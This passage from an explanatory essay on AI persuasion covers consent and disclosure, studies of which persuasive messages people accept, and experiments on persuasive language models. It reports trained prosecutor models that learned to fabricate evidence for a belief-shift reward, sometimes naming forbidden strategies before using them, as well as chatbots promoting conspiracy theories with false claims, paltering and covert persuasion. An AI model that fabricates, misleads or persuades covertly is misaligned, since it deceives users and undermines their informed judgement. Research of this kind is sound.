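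A smoker who has asked for help to stop knows about the influence and wants it, so Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. But agreeing to the goal may not mean agreeing to every method. For example, a smoker who asks for encouragement has not agreed to be given invented statistics. Even a smoker who said "use whatever works" could not tell when a particular claim was a lie.

Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The later answer is weaker evidence of consent, because the persuasion that changed their beliefs may also have produced their approval.

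The last case is a hidden profile. The tuition-fee researchers used a short personality test to help predict people's concerns, and a commercial system could infer the same things from a user's messages without telling them. That would be a privacy problem however the system used the profile, but whether it would also be manipulation depends on the use. The system could tell a traveller who cares about speed that the train is fast, or it could pick a frightening message for someone prone to anxiety.

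El-Sayed and colleagues warn about the second use, but they rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms they compare, and deception and manipulative strategies as the most risky. Simon describes a large British study in which personalising messages did little to make them more persuasive, which supports the low ranking.

### Which kinds of persuasion do people accept?

Researchers have also asked people which persuasion methods they find acceptable. *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) separates the persuader's words from the action they recommend. It adapts the trolley problem, a family of moral dilemmas about killing one person to save more. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and Alex stands on a footbridge beside a very large man. A voice on an intercom urges Alex to push the man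 onto the track, where his body would stop the trolley.

The voice belonged to a stationmaster for some participants and to a computer surveillance system for others. It used a plain argument, the same argument with an emotional appeal, or a lie that the man would survive. The 124 participants, psychology students in northern Italy, judged each message in this and two other trolley scenarios.

| Message | Share who found it morally acceptable |
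|---|---|
| Plain argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Argument plus "you will be a hero" | 37% |
| Argument plus "you will feel guilty for life" | 24% |

The emotional messages contained the whole argument plus a sentence about guilt, so the added sentence lowered acceptance by 33 percentage points. Guerini and colleagues found no evidence that it mattered whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

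A second study, of 237 people in the United States, gave similar results. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi report in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* that 81% of participants called persuasion by machines morally unacceptable in general, but that this attitude didn't affect their judgements of particular messages. A poll about persuasive machines in general may therefore be a poor guide to what people will object to in practice.

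The tolerance of lies is surprising, since El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception among the most harmful mechanisms. Stock and colleagues suggest that a liar takes on all the responsibility, because Alex doesn't know that the push will kill the man. It may also matter that five lives are at stake and there is no time for discussion. Participants were also judging a lie told to Alex, not to themselves. These results are weak evidence of whether people would accept lies from an app designed to persuade them to eat a banana. An acceptable lie is still deception, so acceptance doesn't settle whether a message is manipulative.

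Stock and colleagues want systems to adapt to each listener's moral attitudes. A doctor, for example, might object to an emotional appeal about healthy living but welcome new medical evidence. In one dilemma they describe, a system has no convincing argument for taking polluting waste to a distant depot. They don't say whether it should lie about a fine or argue honestly for the second-best option of labelling the waste and leaving it in the basement depot.

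Adapting to people's moral attitudes could also serve as an excuse for lying to those who tolerate lies. In the second study, 38% of participants belonged to a group that was relatively tolerant of lies, but people who approve of a lie to Alex haven't agreed to be lied to themselves.

Fogg, who named the study of persuasive technology, defined persuasion as an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour without deception or coercion. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kampik and colleagues (2018) widened the definition to cover any information system that proactively affects human behaviour, whether in its users' interests or against them. They then identified deception and coercion on platforms including Slack, Facebook, GitHub and YouTube. The wider definition is more useful for auditing, because under Fogg's definition a deceptive system would not count as persuasive technology.

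The review *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical legal implications* distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and coercion by whether people keep all the alternatives they had. This test identifies coercion, but Anna's selective case would count as persuasion because Bob loses no alternatives.

### Conditions that a persuasion system could meet

Five conditions would each deal with some of these cases:

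| Condition | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The smoker who asked for help | Methods the smoker didn't agree to |
| Disclosure that the system argues for one side | Omissions the listener can now expect | Messages timed for when the listener is tired |
| Truthfulness | False premises | True but selective arguments |
| Room to argue back | Objections the listener already has | Objections the listener has never heard |
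| Inspection of the user model | The hidden profile | A visible profile that helps the system frighten the user |

Disclosure works because it changes what the listener expects. Customers know that a salesperson will leave out a product's faults, so Breakey doesn't count the omission as rational manipulation. A persuasion system could announce at the start that it will present only one side. Designers may be reluctant to do this because Kaptein and colleagues (cited by Guerini and colleagues) found that telling users about influence strategies can make the strategies less effective.

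Breakey proposes a *sunlight test*, which a practice fails if it can work only without the listener's understanding and consent. Disclosure may shrink the effect even if the system wasn't manipulating people, because a Bayesian who learns that the speaker selected the evidence should also change their belief less. If the effect disappeared entirely, that would suggest the system had depended on concealment.

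Truthfulness has to apply to the overall impression as well as to each sentence, or the list of real plane crashes would count as truthful. An older rule, which Guerini and colleagues quote from Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), is that designers should never try to persuade people of anything they themselves wouldn't consent to be persuaded of. This rule limits what designers can persuade people of but not how they do it, so a designer who would be glad to be talked out of smoking could follow it and still invent statistics.

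A text box alone doesn't give users enough room to argue back. In the tuition-fee trial, some dialogues ended before the user could reject the last argument, and Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. Room to argue back also can't help Bob, because he doesn't know which facts are missing. If he already knew those facts, Breakey would not blame Anna for leaving them out, because Bob could bring them up himself.

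Systems with an explicit user model are the easiest to inspect. Carroll and colleagues expect that more transparency would help people decide whether and how to use an AI system, but they note that complex systems are hard to explain to the public. Few users would learn anything from beta curves for 146 arguments. It would be clearer to tell users that the system chose an argument because they seem worried about debt, and they could then correct it. If a language model has no separate user model, its developers would have to build one before they could show it to users.

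Designers could also change the reward used in the search. At the end of a dialogue, the system could state the best counterarguments it had left out, and the reward could depend only on the user's belief after hearing them. In an invented example, a selective strategy raises belief from 0.3 to 0.8, but belief falls to 0.4 when the user hears the missing arguments. A more open strategy raises belief from 0.3 to 0.6, and belief then falls only to 0.55. The revised reward favours the open strategy, whereas a reward based on belief before the counterarguments would favour the selective one.

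This would remove the advantage of hiding arguments that are in the graph, and measuring belief again the next morning would reduce the advantage of catching people when they are tired. Neither change would help with counterarguments the designers never wrote down or false claims the user can't check.

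## What happens when AI systems are trained or told to shift beliefs

A reward that depends only on the listener's belief gives a persuader no reason to prefer honest arguments. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested what language models learn from such a reward. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

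The task was a courtroom game based on the Old Bailey trial records described earlier. The persuader played the prosecutor and got a fixed list of evidence. It sent three messages to a juror, who reported a probability of conviction after each one. The fixed list makes lying easier to detect, because an auditor can check every factual claim against the list instead of investigating what is true in the real world.

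The reward for a game was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief at the start, $\mu_3$ is the belief after the third message, and $r_f$ is a score for writing in the correct format. The first two terms are the belief shift. No term depends on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument was true.

### What the prosecutors learned

The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open-weight models. The juror, a larger model from the same family (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B), began either neutral, with a belief of 0.5, or stubborn, with a belief of 0.1. The researchers used 1,121 trials for training and kept another 100 for testing.

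Training for 100 steps raised the average belief shift Qwen3-4B produced in the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86. Qwen3-8B started lower, at 0.37, and reached the same level. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the juror's average belief in guilt ended at 0.96. The trained prosecutors made this juror almost certain of guilt in nearly every case, however strong or weak the evidence was.

Wei and colleagues had the model that played the juror also check the games for 42 persuasion strategies. They class 11 of these as misaligned, including false information, misrepresentation, threats and "belief coercion". Training raised the average number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%. The number of fabricated claims rose much faster, from about one per game to more than six against the stubborn juror. After training, nearly every game against that juror contained false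 information, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one.

The models also fabricated more in two games they had not trained on, one about persuading a buyer to view a house and one about nutrition advice. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabrications more than doubled.

The list of misaligned strategies doesn't quite match the definitions of manipulation discussed earlier. One example of belief coercion is "I urge you to update your belief", which leaves the juror free to refuse. Anchoring counts as acceptable, although it usually means exploiting people's tendency to rely too much on the first thing they hear. The figures for fabrication are easier to interpret because they depend less on how manipulation is defined.

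Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with a higher final belief across 8,800 games, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest positive associations, but logical appeals had one too. Honest argument could therefore earn a high reward, and training could favour whichever effective methods the models found most easily.

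### Lies and mistakes

Wei and colleagues asked the models about their own fabrications to distinguish deception from honest error. One fabrication concerned the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith amid rumours of a ghost. The model had claimed that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, which the evidence list did not support.

The researchers asked the model in two ways whether the statement was a true fact about the case. In the first, they gave it the case and the evidence. In the second, they replayed the dialogue up to the message before the fabrication, and a judge then interrupted and required the prosecutor to answer truthfully. If the model answered that the statement was false, that suggested deception. If it answered that the statement was true, that suggested a *hallucination*, meaning that the model had failed to detect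 that the evidence didn't support the statement.

Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise than early ones, but later versions of the models were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. The models also accepted more fabrications as true when answering as the prosecutor.

That last result is ambiguous. A model trained to win convictions may tell the judge that a false claim is true for the same reason it told the juror so, and the test would count this second lie as an honest mistake. The plain question avoids the courtroom pressure but shows only what the model can recognise when asked, which may not have influenced what it wrote.

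### Which safeguards worked?

Wei and colleagues trained the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. This suggests that fabrication doesn't come mainly from failing to recognise false claims.

Instructions and good examples reduced the use of misaligned strategies, but both benefits shrank once reinforcement learning with the belief-shift reward began. Before that, a prompt that defined all the strategies reduced the use of misaligned ones by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Further training on 614 clean games played by GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. In some games, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

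Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game. With the stubborn juror, three such strategies would cancel the largest possible gain in belief, and one would pay only if it raised the final belief by more than 0.3. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for Qwen3-4B and the second is for Qwen3-8B, compared with the starting models:

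| Training | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief shift only | Up more than 25% for both | Up about 76% and 132% |
| Guidance and penalty | Down 56.7% and 55.3% | Up 27.3% and 26.0% |
| Guidance, clean examples and penalty | Down 72.1% and 60.5% | Up 31.0% and 48.5% |

The combination in the last row gave the best balance, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The models still became more persuasive, but much less than they did without the penalty.

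The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly in part because of how it is calculated. It depends on whether false information is present, not on the number of false claims, so a prosecutor who has fabricated once can fabricate five more times without increasing the penalty. Penalising each false claim would remove that loophole. The same auditor imposed the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may partly have learned to avoid wording that this auditor recognises.

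The listener in all of these experiments was a language model. Simulated listeners can respond to things that would not move people, such as bare repetition, and "I urge you to update your belief" may work mainly on a model that has to report a number. The experiments show what a persuader can learn from a belief-shift reward, but only experiments with people can show whether false claims would convince them.

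### People can be moved towards false beliefs too

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

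| Model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither version of GPT-4o in the first two rows was significantly better at lowering belief than at raising it. However, the largest changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

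Participants showed little vigilance. In the first experiment, they rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and they thought the model was about equally unbiased in both cases. One reason may be that the model had no visible motive, such as a commission, to make them wary.

The third row shows the effect of a simple safeguard, telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so and often argued against it, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. That implies an average rise of about 7.8 points in the other conversations, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. By this calculation, slightly more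 than half of the improvement came from weaker arguments and the rest from the model's failure to argue the assigned side.

Checking each claim has limits, because belief in the theory still rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, and a penalty for fabrication would not prevent it. The genuine plane crashes mentioned earlier are an example.

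GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment mostly complied, so developers can build this safeguard, but not all of them had. Newer models have since surpassed all four and may behave differently.

After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and dealt with the specific claims each person had heard, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

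### More information or better-chosen information?

If people can't tell which claims are false, a persuader may be more convincing simply by making more claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group who chatted about something non-political.

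The human persuaders included crowdworkers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive than every group. Coaching the debaters with the same AI didn't significantly improve their results.

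The researchers then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Gap to unrestricted AI in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' suspicions that their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

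The restriction changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't prove that the number of claims was the cause. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by giving information. Still, human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Training for persuasion appears to work similarly on people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on an earlier set of British experiments. Models trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without such training, according to LSE's news report on the research, *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Arguments packed with information persuaded best but tended to be less accurate. This resembles the courtroom result, although here the inaccuracy was associated with dense information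 in general, not specifically with a reward for shifting beliefs.

These findings challenge the idea, central to computational persuasion, that success depends on choosing the right argument for each listener. Simon reports that in those British experiments, adding facts increased persuasion more than adapting messages to people's attitudes and demographics. A system that stated every available reply received the maximum on Hadoux and colleagues' concern score. This looked like a flaw in the score, but stating every reply may be a reasonable policy for a language model that can make dozens of claims in a few minutes.

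Making more claims could work because listeners differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may raise the chance that a listener meets the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose a persuader has ten arguments and each listener would be moved by only one of them. Choosing an argument at random succeeds 10% of the time, and a user model that picks the right argument half the time succeeds 50% of the time. Stating all ten always succeeds if the listener reads them, so the user model helps only when there isn't room for all ten.

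A user model would matter less under two other explanations. Each claim might add a little to belief, or a long list might make the case look strong whatever the claims are. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. An experiment could show this by giving two groups the same number of claims, chosen by a belief model for one group and at random for the other.

The evidence on tailoring also concerns profiles of listeners more than replies in conversation. A model that answers the objection a person has just typed is tailoring its reply, even if it stores no probabilities about them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model. Responding to the listener may explain part of this difference, but a conversation also has room for more information.

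A large shift in attitude doesn't guarantee action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used real petitions and found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on actions. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI also raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

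These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes on a conversation that the researchers had set up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion has to fit into ordinary use of a chatbot. The field experiment assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

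- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

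The large effect of the open conversation agrees with the earlier experiments. For example, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The covert result differs because it is an average over everyone who uses the chatbot, whether or not they discuss the policy, whereas an experiment with an assigned conversation measures the effect on people who have that conversation. To use invented figures, if only one user in ten discussed the policy and each of them moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average effect would be 0.034.

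The covert arguments may also have been weaker, because a chatbot that must hide its aim can't make dozens of claims for its position. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a similar difference in a setting where the topic always comes up. In this 2026 study, 2,012 people used a shopping assistant or a search page to choose a book. When the assistant could persuade freely, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, and fewer did when it had to be subtle. Even the subtle assistant sold far more sponsored books than placing them in the search results did.

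Fading can explain only part of the gap. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to wear off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month. A loss on that scale would reduce the open conversation's effect from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Simon also thinks the hard part is getting people's attention, and cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional campaigning. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence that the effects found in the laboratory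 occur in the real world.

The field result is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change most users' politics by slipping in arguments. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a conversation, such as someone who asks a chatbot whether a conspiracy theory is true. It also gives little reason to doubt the health systems that researchers in computational persuasion set out to build, since a smoker who asks for help has already agreed to an open conversation.

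### Rules on manipulation and disclosure

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The prohibition in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, covers an AI system only if four conditions hold together:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
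3. It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

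A belief shift alone doesn't meet these conditions, because the Act requires a decision and significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that used invented evidence to persuade someone of a harmless conspiracy theory, but it probably would cover one that used the same method to talk a patient out of cancer treatment. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a model like the trained prosecutor, which nobody told to fabricate evidence.

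Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure may do little to weaken persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect.

Telling people about the persuader's aim has a clearer effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, run in the week before Article 50 took effect. Only the disclosure differed between the three groups. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive. In an American experiment with 2,144 people by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), a short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%. People who saw the warning also argued back more.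 Both results fit the models of vigilance described earlier.

The leading AI laboratories have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first framework, published in December 2023. It dropped the category in the April 2025 version and left persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and use, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its October 2024 policy but made no commitments about it, saying that researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough.

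Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm as a result. To apply this threshold, a laboratory must decide what to measure. A test in assigned conversations could show an effect like the 21 percentage points in Kalla's experiment, while a test of covert persuasion in everyday use might show an effect of only one percentage point.
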